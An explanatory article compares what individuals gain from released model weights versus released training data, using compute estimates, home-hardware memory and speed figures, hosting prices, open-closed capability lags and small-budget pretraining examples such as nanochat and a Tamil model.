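# Model Weights or Training Data: Which Gives Individual Users More Capability?

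## What are weights, training data and training compute, and what does releasing each one hand over?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. To build one, developers choose a structure containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, then run an algorithm that adjusts the numbers until the program predicts a very large body of text well. The final numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters, and the text is its training data. Its training compute is the arithmetic used to turn the data into the weights, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

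A developer can keep all of this private and sell access over the internet, as OpenAI does with GPT and Anthropic does with Claude. Or it can publish some of it, usually the weights and much more rarely the data. The developer has already paid for the computation that produced the weights, so people who download them don't have to. Anyone who starts from the data has to pay for that computation again to get a model.

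### From text to weights

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), model development starts with collecting and cleaning data. Developers and data workers gather text, mostly from the internet, and remove duplicates and unwanted material. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the token that follows. The training code compares this prediction with the actual token and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

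Post-training turns the base model into something most people would want to use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training code rewards the better ones, using human ratings or an automatic check such as whether code runs. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone.

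"Training data" covers two kinds of data that can differ greatly in size. The Japanese models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) were each pretrained on about 10.5 trillion tokens, which would take up about 40 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token of English. Fine-tuning data can be far smaller. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, taken from a stronger model's outputs in a technique known as distillation. Some developers name the two kinds separately. The model card for *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, from the American non-profit Ai2, lists Dolma 3 as the pretraining dataset and Dolci as the post-training datasets. A developer that announces it has "released the data" may mean only one of the two kinds.

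### Counting the computation

Two rules of thumb give the amount of arithmetic involved:

- training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters, for each token the model processes

Inference means running a trained model. It takes about two operations per weight for each token, because the program multiplies each weight by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum. Training needs the same forward pass, plus a backward pass in which the algorithm works out how much each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, which brings the total for training to about six per weight for each token. Both rules leave out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the input. They are good for estimating orders of magnitude, but not much more precise than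 that.

"Active" matters because many current models are mixtures of experts, in which much of the network is split into blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. The LLM-jp team trained one model of each type on the same number of tokens. Their dense model uses all 8.59 billion of its parameters on every token, so training it took about 6 × 8.59 billion × 10.5 trillion, or 5.4 × 10²³ operations. Their mixture has 32.14 billion parameters but uses only 3.83 billion on any one token. The training formula also uses the active count, which gives 2.4 × 10²³ operations, less than half as many for a model with nearly four times the weights. The computer still has to hold all 32 billion parameters in memory, since the next token may need any of them.

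Dividing the rule for training a model by the rule for running it shows how much computation downloading the weights saves. Training a model on *D* tokens takes as much arithmetic as running it on 3*D* tokens, which is 31.5 trillion tokens for the dense LLM-jp model. A person who ran a million tokens a day through that model would need about 86,000 years to use as much computation as its training did.

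Nobody can publish compute in the way they publish a file. Once spent it is gone, and the weights are what remains of it.

### What is in the download

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes the same distinction in a Harvard lecture, though *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) calls the second kind "open source", a term whose meaning people still dispute. Lambert also points to cases in between, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which come with much of their training data but not all of it.

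Kimi K3 is a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active per token. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about four and a half bits per parameter. Moonshot is therefore distributing the model in quantised form, with fewer bits per weight than the 16 that developers commonly use, which saves memory but may reduce quality. The licence covers weights, configuration files, inference and training code, and documentation, but lists no dataset. Its commercial conditions hardly affect individuals, since the main one applies to companies that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million a year. Someone who downloads K3 may therefore run and alter it more or less freely, but has no copy of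 the text it was trained on and could not retrain it from scratch.

Olmicro, which Ai2 published on 30 November 2026, is an example of a fully open release. It consists of five small base models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *Olmicro* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, lists the training data, the training code, the logs, the evaluation outputs and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points during training. This unusually complete download gives researchers nearly everything they need to study how a model learns. Ai2 also reports that the largest model reached 77.3% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, after post-training with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The release includes neither the post-trained models nor the post-training code, so anyone who wants a helpful assistant has to do that stage themselves.

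K3 has about a thousand times as many parameters as the largest Olmicro model. Some fully open models are larger than Olmicro, including the 32-billion-parameter model in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* and the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, which has up to 70 billion parameters, but the biggest open-weight models are released without their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. If people get more out of K3 than out of Olmicro, most of the difference probably comes from the model's size and funding, so it is weak evidence about whether publishing data is worthwhile.

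### Running, adapting and rebuilding

A person can do three main things with a published model: run it as it is, adapt it, or rebuild it by training a comparable model from scratch. Adapting usually means fine-tuning, which is training the model a little further on a small dataset. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists what each component of a model lets people do, and the table draws on that list. The computation column applies the two rules of thumb to the dense LLM-jp model.

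| Task | What the person must have | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run: produce a 1,000-token answer | Weights, architecture, inference code | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| Adapt: fine-tune on 10 million tokens | The same, plus fine-tuning data and code for training | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Rebuild: train on 10.5 trillion tokens | Pretraining data, architecture, training code | 5.4 × 10²³ |

Suppose the person has one data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The fine-tuning then takes about twenty minutes and the rebuilding about 43 years. (Memory limits complicate both figures, and most home computers are far slower.)

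Some entries in the middle column are harder to obtain than others. Seger and colleagues note that weights do nothing on their own, because a computer also needs the architecture, the description of how the numbers fit together. Missing inference code is a small obstacle, since outside programmers can easily write their own. Missing know-how is a bigger obstacle. Seger and colleagues list "tacit knowledge" as a separate component, meaning the unwritten experience that helps engineers train advanced models and that no download includes. They also point out that a person who retrains a model from published code may get different weights from the original developer's, which might work just as well. A rebuild therefore succeeds if the new model has similar ability, even if its weights differ.

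People can also search and read training data, which takes little computing power. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of research that can't be done with weights alone. To find out whether a model amplifies a bias, researchers have to compare it with the text it learned from, and to find out whether a high test score is genuine, they have to check whether the training data included the test questions. Access to the data therefore makes individual researchers more capable, though it doesn't give them a more capable model.

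### Gain compared with what?

Kapoor and colleagues wrote mainly about misuse, and they focus on marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds to what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already pose. Their procedure is to name the threat and who would carry it out, then describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models. They then look for evidence that open models increase the risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state their assumptions. An open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so can the internet, and an analysis that leaves this out overstates what the model adds. They judge the added risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, partly because users can fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, which was much harder with older tools.

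The same subtraction works for useful capability. Let *V*(*S*) be the best result that a given person, with a given budget and purpose, can get from everything already available to them, *S*. The gain from a new release *R* is then

*V*(*S* + *R*) − *V*(*S*).

The answer depends on what is already in *S*. A second open-weight model of similar quality adds little to the first. Pretraining data may add nothing for a person without the means to train on it, but a good deal for a researcher who already has the matching weights and wants to explain how the model behaves. Bengio and colleagues point out that many releases can each look marginal when people judge them one at a time and still add up to a large change. They make this point about risk, but it seems to apply equally to capability.

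For most people *S* includes paid services. Moonshot was already selling access to K3 before it published the weights, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to the article *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*. Someone who only wanted answers from K3 therefore gained very little from the release. The release did give people more control, since they could now run the model without sending their documents to Moonshot, alter the weights themselves, and keep a copy that the company cannot withdraw. Some paid services also let customers adapt a model. OpenAI, for one, has let them fine-tune GPT-5. Closed models also usually reach a given level of performance first. Mozilla's analysts cite an average lag of about four months before open-weight models catch up, so a person who only wants the best answer may do better to go on paying.

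All of this assumes that the person can use what the developer has published. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption often fails, and that a published component is of no use until people can also access it. The paper divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (skills, interfaces, licences) and utility (whether the system handles, say, the languages or document length the person needs). On resourcing, it gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, but which needs at least eight NVIDIA H100 chips to run even in a compressed form. The chips alone cost $200,000 by the paper's estimate. If K3 needs a fifth more memory than its own 1.56 terabytes, as the paper estimates for models in general, it takes fourteen of the larger H200 chips, which cost about $450,000 at the early-2025 prices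 the paper uses. That is at or beyond the limit for a small actor, meaning an individual, research group or small firm with up to some hundreds of thousands of dollars to spend on AI.

With weights, though, someone else can buy the chips. A hosting company can download the model once and charge for access by the token, so a user needs only a few dollars and an internet connection. Pretraining data offers no such shortcut, even when the files are easy to store. The Pile, a well-known public collection of text, takes up 1,346 gigabytes by Solaiman and colleagues' figures, slightly less than the weights of K3, and they describe it as relatively accessible to host. But an individual who downloads it still lacks the computation to turn it into a model. Cloud companies give away some credits, but hardly enough for a pretraining run. More often, individuals benefit indirectly, when an organisation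 with enough chips trains on the public data and publishes the resulting weights. The Pile contributed to Meta's LLaMA in this way, and many people who never opened the dataset have used models trained on it.

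## What can an individual do with released weights alone?

A person who has a model's weights but none of its training data can run the model at home if their computer has enough memory. Otherwise, they can pay a hosting company to run the same weights. Home computers usually run out of memory before computing power, so memory largely determines which models a person can run at home.

### Fitting a model into memory

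The weights take up this much space:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 GB of memory at the usual 16 bits per weight and 16 GB at 4 bits. Many people who run models at home use a gaming graphics card, which has its own fast memory, called VRAM. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 has 24 GB of it and the newer RTX 5090 has 32 GB. The 16-bit version is much too big for either card, but the 4-bit version fits on both with some space left.

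The program needs that space to run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, allows 6.6 GiB for the key-value cache in a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, plus 2 GiB for overheads. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.) The cache holds intermediate results for every token so far, so that the program doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. Epoch AI also allows 0.54 bytes for each 4-bit weight rather than exactly half a byte. A 32-billion-parameter model then needs 16.1 + 6.6 + 2 = 24.7 GiB, which fits on the RTX 5090 but not, after all, on the RTX 4090. Epoch AI puts the limits at about 40 billion parameters for the RTX 5090 and 27 billion for the RTX 4090.

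Longer conversations need more memory. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and Epoch AI notes that their output can average 20,000 tokens. That would raise the cache to 15 GiB and the total to about 33 GiB, too much even for the RTX 5090. Some newer models use far less memory for the cache. In InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*, Mark Bartlett tested a model that Alibaba released in early December 2026. On a 24 GB card, its memory use peaked at 22.3 GiB with 8,192 tokens of context and at 22.5 GiB with room for 32,768. Whether a model like this fits on a card depends almost entirely on the size of its weights.

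Kimi K3 is far too large for any of these cards. Its weights take up 1.56 TB, which would fill 49 RTX 5090s, and the cache brings the total to somewhat over fifty. An ordinary PC has room for one or two. At $2,500 a card, the upper end of Epoch AI's price range for August 2025, fifty cards cost $125,000.

Apple's desktop computers are a cheaper way to get a lot of memory because their main and graphics processors share it. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison expected that two Mac Studios with 512 GB each, at $10,000 apiece, could run Kimi K2.5, K3's trillion-parameter predecessor. K3 would need four of these machines.

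### Storing each weight in fewer bits

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of a small number of allowed values. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software usually divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. Storing these scales accounts for the extra 0.04 bytes.

Quantisation to around 4 bits per weight seems to do little damage, though estimates differ. ByteShape's *ShapeLearn-Lite Held Up. ShapeLearn Did Better* (2026) reports that a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B with 3.84 bits per weight kept 99.63% of the quality of the 16-bit original. ByteShape both made and tested the quantised version. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, puts the typical loss at one to three points on an index where the previous 27-billion-parameter Qwen scored 46. That is a loss of 2 to 7%, compared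 with 0.37% in ByteShape's test.

The risk of damaging the model grows below 4 bits. According to Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* guide, the 27B model needs 56 GB of memory at 16 bits, 16 to 19 GB at 4 bits, and only 7 to 8 GB at 1 bit, which many ordinary laptops have. But TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) tested a 1-bit version and found it badly damaged.

A better way to get down to very few bits per weight is to use more bits for some parts of the model than for others. One programmer's version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, uses about 2 bits for most of the weights and 8 bits for the parts that suffer most from rounding. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the file is 80.8 GB, an average of 2.3 bits per weight, and fits on a laptop with 128 GB of memory.

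Some developers do the quantisation themselves. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to work with 4-bit weights, so home users run it at full quality.

### Getting a useful speed

A model that fits in memory may still be too slow to use. To produce one token, the computer has to read all the active weights from memory, and for a single user this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. That gives an upper limit:

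tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* lists the RTX 5090's bandwidth as 1.8 TB per second and the 4-bit model's size as about 17 GB, so the card can generate at most about 106 tokens per second. Software that drafts several tokens at once and then checks them can exceed this limit. On an Apple laptop that reads 546 GB per second, a 70-billion-parameter model of about 40 GB could generate 13 or 14 tokens per second at best, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports 8 to 12.

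Mixture-of-experts models are much faster for their size because the computer reads only the few blocks that each token uses. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, and the same laptop runs it at 40 to 60 tokens per second. The model still takes up 63 GB of memory, so this design helps people with plenty of slow memory more than people with a little fast memory.

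It also makes offloading practical. Offloading means leaving some of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory (RAM), which is slower than VRAM but cheaper. In Bartlett's tests, Qwen4-35B-A3B produced 127 tokens per second with the main part of the model on a 24 GB RTX 3090. With all the experts in RAM, it produced 42 tokens per second but used only 3.5 GiB of the card's memory. Reading the prompt slowed down more, from about 4,600 tokens per second to 610, so a 10,000-token document takes 16 seconds instead of two.

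Some people have gone further, leaving the experts on the computer's solid-state drive and fetching the ones needed for each token. Willison collected several such reports. The table lists them with Bartlett's figures and a result for the small gpt-oss-20b on an old card, from *A six-year-old NVIDIA RTX 3090* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). The last column shows how long each machine would take to write 20,000 tokens if its speed stayed constant.

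| Model | Machine | Where most weights are | Tokens per second | Time for 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | RTX 3090, 24 GB | Graphics card | 144 | 2 minutes |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | RTX 3090, 24 GB | Graphics card | 127 | 3 minutes |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | RTX 3060, 12 GB | Card and RAM | 34 | 10 minutes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion) | Two Mac Studios, 512 GB each | Shared memory | 15 | 22 minutes |
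| Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Apple M4 Max, 128 GB | Solid-state drive | 1.7 | 3.3 hours |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | iPhone | Phone storage | 0.6 | 9.3 hours |

The bottom two rows are impressive engineering, but few people would wait that long for an answer. The RTX 3060 result probably matters more, since it means a cheap 12 GB card can run a recent model at a comfortable reading speed.

Long conversations slow models down, by 30 to 50% after about 10,000 tokens on recent Apple laptops, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. Settings also affect speed. Qwen4-35B-A3B has an 11.5 GB lookup table, not counted in the "35B" of its name, that works well from RAM or even from disk. When Bartlett forced the table onto the graphics card with a more heavily quantised version of the model, speed dropped to 2.25 tokens per second, about a sixtieth of the same version's speed with the table in RAM.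 A beginner who picked the wrong setting might well conclude that the computer was too weak.

People use these models for real work. The TerminalBytes blogger left Qwen3.8 27B running on a Mac Studio for ten days, and it summarised news feeds and renamed and filed scanned documents. Microsoft's *Qwen3.8-27B on a Lenovo laptop* (2026) describes the same model running as a coding agent on a laptop with 64 GB of shared memory.

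### How far behind is a model that runs at home?

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated how long a model that runs on a single gaming card takes to match the best model anywhere. They counted only open-weight models that fit at 4 bits on the best gaming card available, which meant up to 28 billion parameters when that card was the RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion after the RTX 5090 came out. They drew one trend line through the scores of the leading small models and another through those of the leading models of any size, and measured the average time between the two lines.

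The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. It was 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from many tests, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI summarises these lags as 6 to 12 months.

These four results are closer to two estimates of the lag, because the Intelligence Index included both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro: about seven months from exams and about a year from human judgement. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The LM Arena result fits that warning, although small models were also catching up there, gaining 125 points a year against 80 for the leading models. The estimates also need caution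 because Artificial Analysis tests models at full precision, while the home user runs a quantised copy.

The four-month lag that Mozilla's analysts cite comes from a different study, which Jack Edwards and Emberson published in May 2026. It covers open-weight models of any size, including those too large for any home computer, and compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score combining many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The gap in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

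The test for catching up is lenient. The researchers repeatedly resampled the benchmark results, and an open model passed if it came out ahead in just 5% of the samples. If they had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. They add that the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't practise on, and closed companies sometimes don't release their best models.

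More recent estimates of the lag are mostly between five and seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study from October 2026 that puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, and one from September that puts it at about seven months for working out furniture assembly from photographs. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) measures how long open models took to overtake the first leading closed models of the "agentic" period, in which models carry out long tasks with tools. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. The methods and tasks differ so much that I wouldn't read a trend into these numbers.

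The gap also differs for models small enough to run at home. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5 at its medium setting. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier, which is in line with Epoch AI's range. In August, Qwen3.8 27B reached 52. Willison pointed out that this equalled GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper closed models, and was one point below an open model with 753 billion parameters. Mozilla's September report puts the best model for a single graphics processor 23 points below the top of the index and the best for a single server ten points below, but the single-processor figure probably predates Qwen3.8 27B.

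Small models know fewer facts than large ones, a weakness that overall scores hide. On a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5 27B −42, a much larger model from the same family −30, and GPT-5 −10. Extra reasoning doesn't supply missing facts, but a home user can partly compensate by giving the model documents or a search tool.

Small models also need a lot of time to reach their best scores. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* page lists the model at 20 points at its highest reasoning setting and 10 with reasoning off. These scores come from a newer and harder version of the index, so the 20 is not comparable with the earlier 52. At the highest setting, an average task took 28.8 minutes on a hosted service running at 64 tokens per second. A home computer at half that speed would need nearly an hour.

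### Renting the same weights from a host

People who can't run a model themselves can pay a hosting company to run it. Soon after Moonshot released K3's weights, seven companies were offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Most of them charged the same as Moonshot. Smaller models can be very cheap. DeepSeek's updated V4 Flash, a 167 GB download, cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens.

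Hosts can charge so little partly because they serve many people at once. Their chips read the weights from memory and use them for a whole batch of requests, while a home computer does the same reading for one person.

Users who rely on a host give up some privacy, because their documents go to the host, and they can't be as sure which version of the model they are getting. Willison describes a test in which Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on different hosts and got inconsistent results from supposedly the same model. A host may quantise the weights further or configure the software badly, and its customers can't see this directly. They can compare it with another host, or switch if the price goes up. Users of a closed model can't do either. Someone with more technical skill can rent chips by the hour and install the weights themselves, so they know which version they are using.

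### What the weights add when a better model is for sale

Closed models still lead on several kinds of work. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 rating points on professional knowledge work, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of the facts hidden in a million tokens of text, compared with 41% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. K3 did come first in a ranking of website coding. Cloutier and colleagues found that it also beat Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

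Open models are often cheaper to use than closed ones, but not always. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated an average cost per task of $0.94 for the open K3 and $2.75 for the closed Fable 5, which scored three points higher. The closed GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 and scored within one point of Fable 5. Another closed model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $0.21, less than the open GLM-5.2 at $0.32. Open models may still be holding down the prices of closed ones. Interconnects' essay *Kimi K3* argues that strong open models cut the profit margins of closed companies. If so, people who never use an open model benefit too.

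Running a model at home saves money only for heavy users. A $2,500 graphics card costs about as much as ten years of a $20 monthly subscription, or one year of a $200 one. Hosts charge $3 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8 27B, so the price of the card would buy 833 million tokens. At 100 tokens per second, the card would need more than three months of nonstop use to produce that many. Someone who runs agents all day would recover the cost several times sooner, because agents reread so much text. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the model read 77 tokens for every one it wrote, which adds $7.70 to $38.50 to the hosted price of each million output tokens, depending on how much of the input the host has cached. Electricity is a minor expense. The graphics processor in the TerminalBytes blogger's Mac drew 64 watts while generating text.

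Home users also have to buy a lot of memory. In *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, Ackerman (2026) notes that the best versions of the new computers for local AI have 128 GB, and names expensive memory as one of the main obstacles. The expense affects home users more than people who rent, because a host can spread the cost over thousands of customers.

Cost and maintenance seem to put people off open models more than quality does. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a problem with open models and 24% named maintenance, while 17% said the models weren't good enough.

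Downloading a model gives users privacy and the freedom to modify it, regardless of price. Hetzscholdt, for example, imported years of ChatGPT conversations into a searchable archive on a home PC.

A downloaded copy also keeps working when the seller runs out of capacity, as Moonshot did in July 2026 when it paused new subscriptions to K3. But the developer may not release the weights of its next model. Alibaba published the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 model in the summer of 2026. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November the company kept the weights of its next flagship private. People who had downloaded the older model could keep using it but had to pay Alibaba for access to the new one.

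## What can an individual do with released training data, and is compute the obstacle?

A person who has a model's pretraining data but not its weights must train a model before they can use one. That model's quality depends heavily on how much computing power they have.

### What $2,500 of computing buys

Take a budget of $2,500, about the price of the gaming card that runs a 27-billion-parameter model at home. Suppose the person spends it on renting H100s, NVIDIA data-centre chips from 2022, at $2.50 an hour. That buys 1,000 hours. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, the total is

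1,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.44 × 10²¹ operations.

They could spend this on a large model that reads little text or a small model that reads a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best balance by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula for the loss *L*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

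*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Both exponents are roughly a third, so a given amount of computation lowers the loss most when *N* and *D* increase in about equal proportion, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat the laboratory's earlier Gopher model, which had four times the parameters and had used about the same computation on much less text.

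With *D* = 20*N*, the rule of thumb for training (6 × parameters × tokens) becomes 120*N*². Then

*N* = √(1.44 × 10²¹ ÷ 120) ≈ 3.5 billion parameters,

and the training text comes to about 70 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule considers only the cost of training. Someone who plans to run the model a lot might prefer a smaller one that has read more, such as a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 240 billion tokens, which costs the same to train.

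The price is somewhat out of date. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, so $2,500 buys about 850 hours. Casual customers may pay more. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals but a median advertised rate of $3.53. These differences don't matter much, because the best model size grows only with the square root of compute. The person gets 3.2 billion parameters at $2.95 an hour and 2.9 billion at $3.53.

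The assumed speed is also a little high. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, reports that a 4-billion-parameter model took 1,700 GPU-hours to train on 80 billion tokens, using default code on chips about as fast as the H100. That is 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU. At this speed and the November price, the budget covers training a model with about 2.8 billion parameters on about 56 billion tokens.

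Now compare this with a leading open-weight model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, a figure it rates as "likely" rather than "confident". That is about 4,000 times what $2,500 buys at the original price, and would cost about $12 million to rent at the November price. A gaming card that sustained 9 × 10¹³ operations a second would need two thousand years, and it couldn't hold the model in memory anyway. (Training takes far more memory than running, because the computer also stores the gradients and the optimiser's running averages. In a common setup that comes to 16 bytes per parameter, or 56 GB for the 3.5-billion-parameter model.)

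Under the Chinchilla formula, 4,000 times the computation is enough to train a model with about 63 times the parameters on 63 times the tokens. With exponents of a third, this cuts the removable part of the error to about a quarter of its previous size. Even small improvements in prediction have accompanied large improvements in what models can do.

### What people have trained on small budgets

The best-known cheap training run uses *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that covers every stage from splitting text into tokens to chatting with the finished model. The goal is to beat GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a score that combines 22 benchmarks. Training GPT-2 would have cost about $43,000 at the prices of the time. By early March 2026, nanochat needed two hours on eight H100s, or about $48. RepoPilot, an automatic guide to code repositories, lists the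 latest record as 1.65 hours, set on 14 March, which would cost $39 at the November price.

The resulting model is a toy that writes stories and poems and makes up facts about itself. Karpathy compares using it to "talking to a kindergartener". But the user can change anything in the process and see the effect within hours. Switching to a different public dataset, for example, cut training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, one of the larger improvements.

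University researchers can go only a little further. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics, most of them PhD students, about the computing they could use. They typically had one to eight chips for days at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent any. One professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090 gaming cards in a desktop computer. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, so the percentages may not represent academics generally.

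The researchers then measured how long various chips would take to reproduce known models. They timed a few training steps, tried different ways of saving memory, and extrapolated to the full run. EleutherAI, a non-profit, had trained one of these models, Pythia-1B, on the Pile using 64 chips for three days. A single H100 would take 34 days, which costs about $2,400 at the November price, almost exactly the budget in the example. Eight RTX 3090s would take 30 days, and one would take 370. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, even eight H100s would take 32 days, and no single chip in the study could train it.

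A beginner could easily waste three-quarters of the money, because the best settings were on average 4.3 times as fast as the defaults. Someone who reproduces Pythia-1B ends up with a model that anyone can already download. The data is worth having if the person wants to change something, for example to remove one kind of text and see what the model fails to learn.

Some people do get a model they couldn't have downloaded. *ufakzeka-1* (Teke, 2026) describes a 151-million-parameter Turkish model trained on 13.5 billion tokens of openly licensed text. The whole project cost about $286. The model scored higher than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is three times its size, on all but one of the Turkish tests Teke ran. But Teke calls it "a research model, not an assistant". It invents facts and can't write code. An AI assistant graded 50 of the model's conversational turns, rating 27 good and 14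 bad.

*Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan G and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a more ambitious project, a Tamil model with 2.53 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. That is very close to the Chinchilla ratio and to what $2,500 buys. The team wanted to train from scratch partly because existing models split Tamil words into too many tokens. Qwen2.5 uses an average of 9.44 tokens per Tamil word, about six times Agaram's 1.55.

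Agaram scored 56.9 on a standard test of translation into Tamil, compared with 49.2 for Sarvam-1, an Indian model of similar size trained on about 80 times as many tokens across eleven languages. Agaram also beat Google's Gemma 4 E4B, both as released and after the team fine-tuned it on their own data. But the fine-tuned Gemma answered more everyday questions well, and Agaram scored close to chance on factual knowledge. A small team with good data can therefore beat released weights at a narrow task they chose, but it's much harder to match the general knowledge that comes from a big training run.

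The team also lacked good data, which may have been a bigger problem than compute. They searched 314 public datasets without finding a large, clean source of Tamil prose to add to their web text. They then ran text-recognition software on 625,048 scanned pages, and discovered only by reading samples by hand that one of their quality filters was discarding good Tamil. Their first model was poor at open conversation, and they never released it to the public. A good public dataset might have saved people working in Tamil months of work.

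In both projects, the final training run was a small part of the total cost. Pretraining accounted for about $66 of Teke's $286, and most of the rest went to fine-tuning attempts and testing. The Agaram team spent about $13,900 on two models, but by the rule of thumb, the final pretraining run needed only about 530 H100-hours, or $1,600. Someone with $2,500 for a whole project, including mistakes, should probably plan on a model of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters rather than 3.5 billion.

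### What fully open models cost

The better fully open models cost a thousand times more to train. *Olmo 3*, the report on Ai2's models, gives an unusually complete account of the cost. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, including nine days of post-training. That comes to $2.75 million at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ai2 assumes, or $4.1 million at the November price. Neither figure includes salaries or the experiments on smaller models that produced the recipe.

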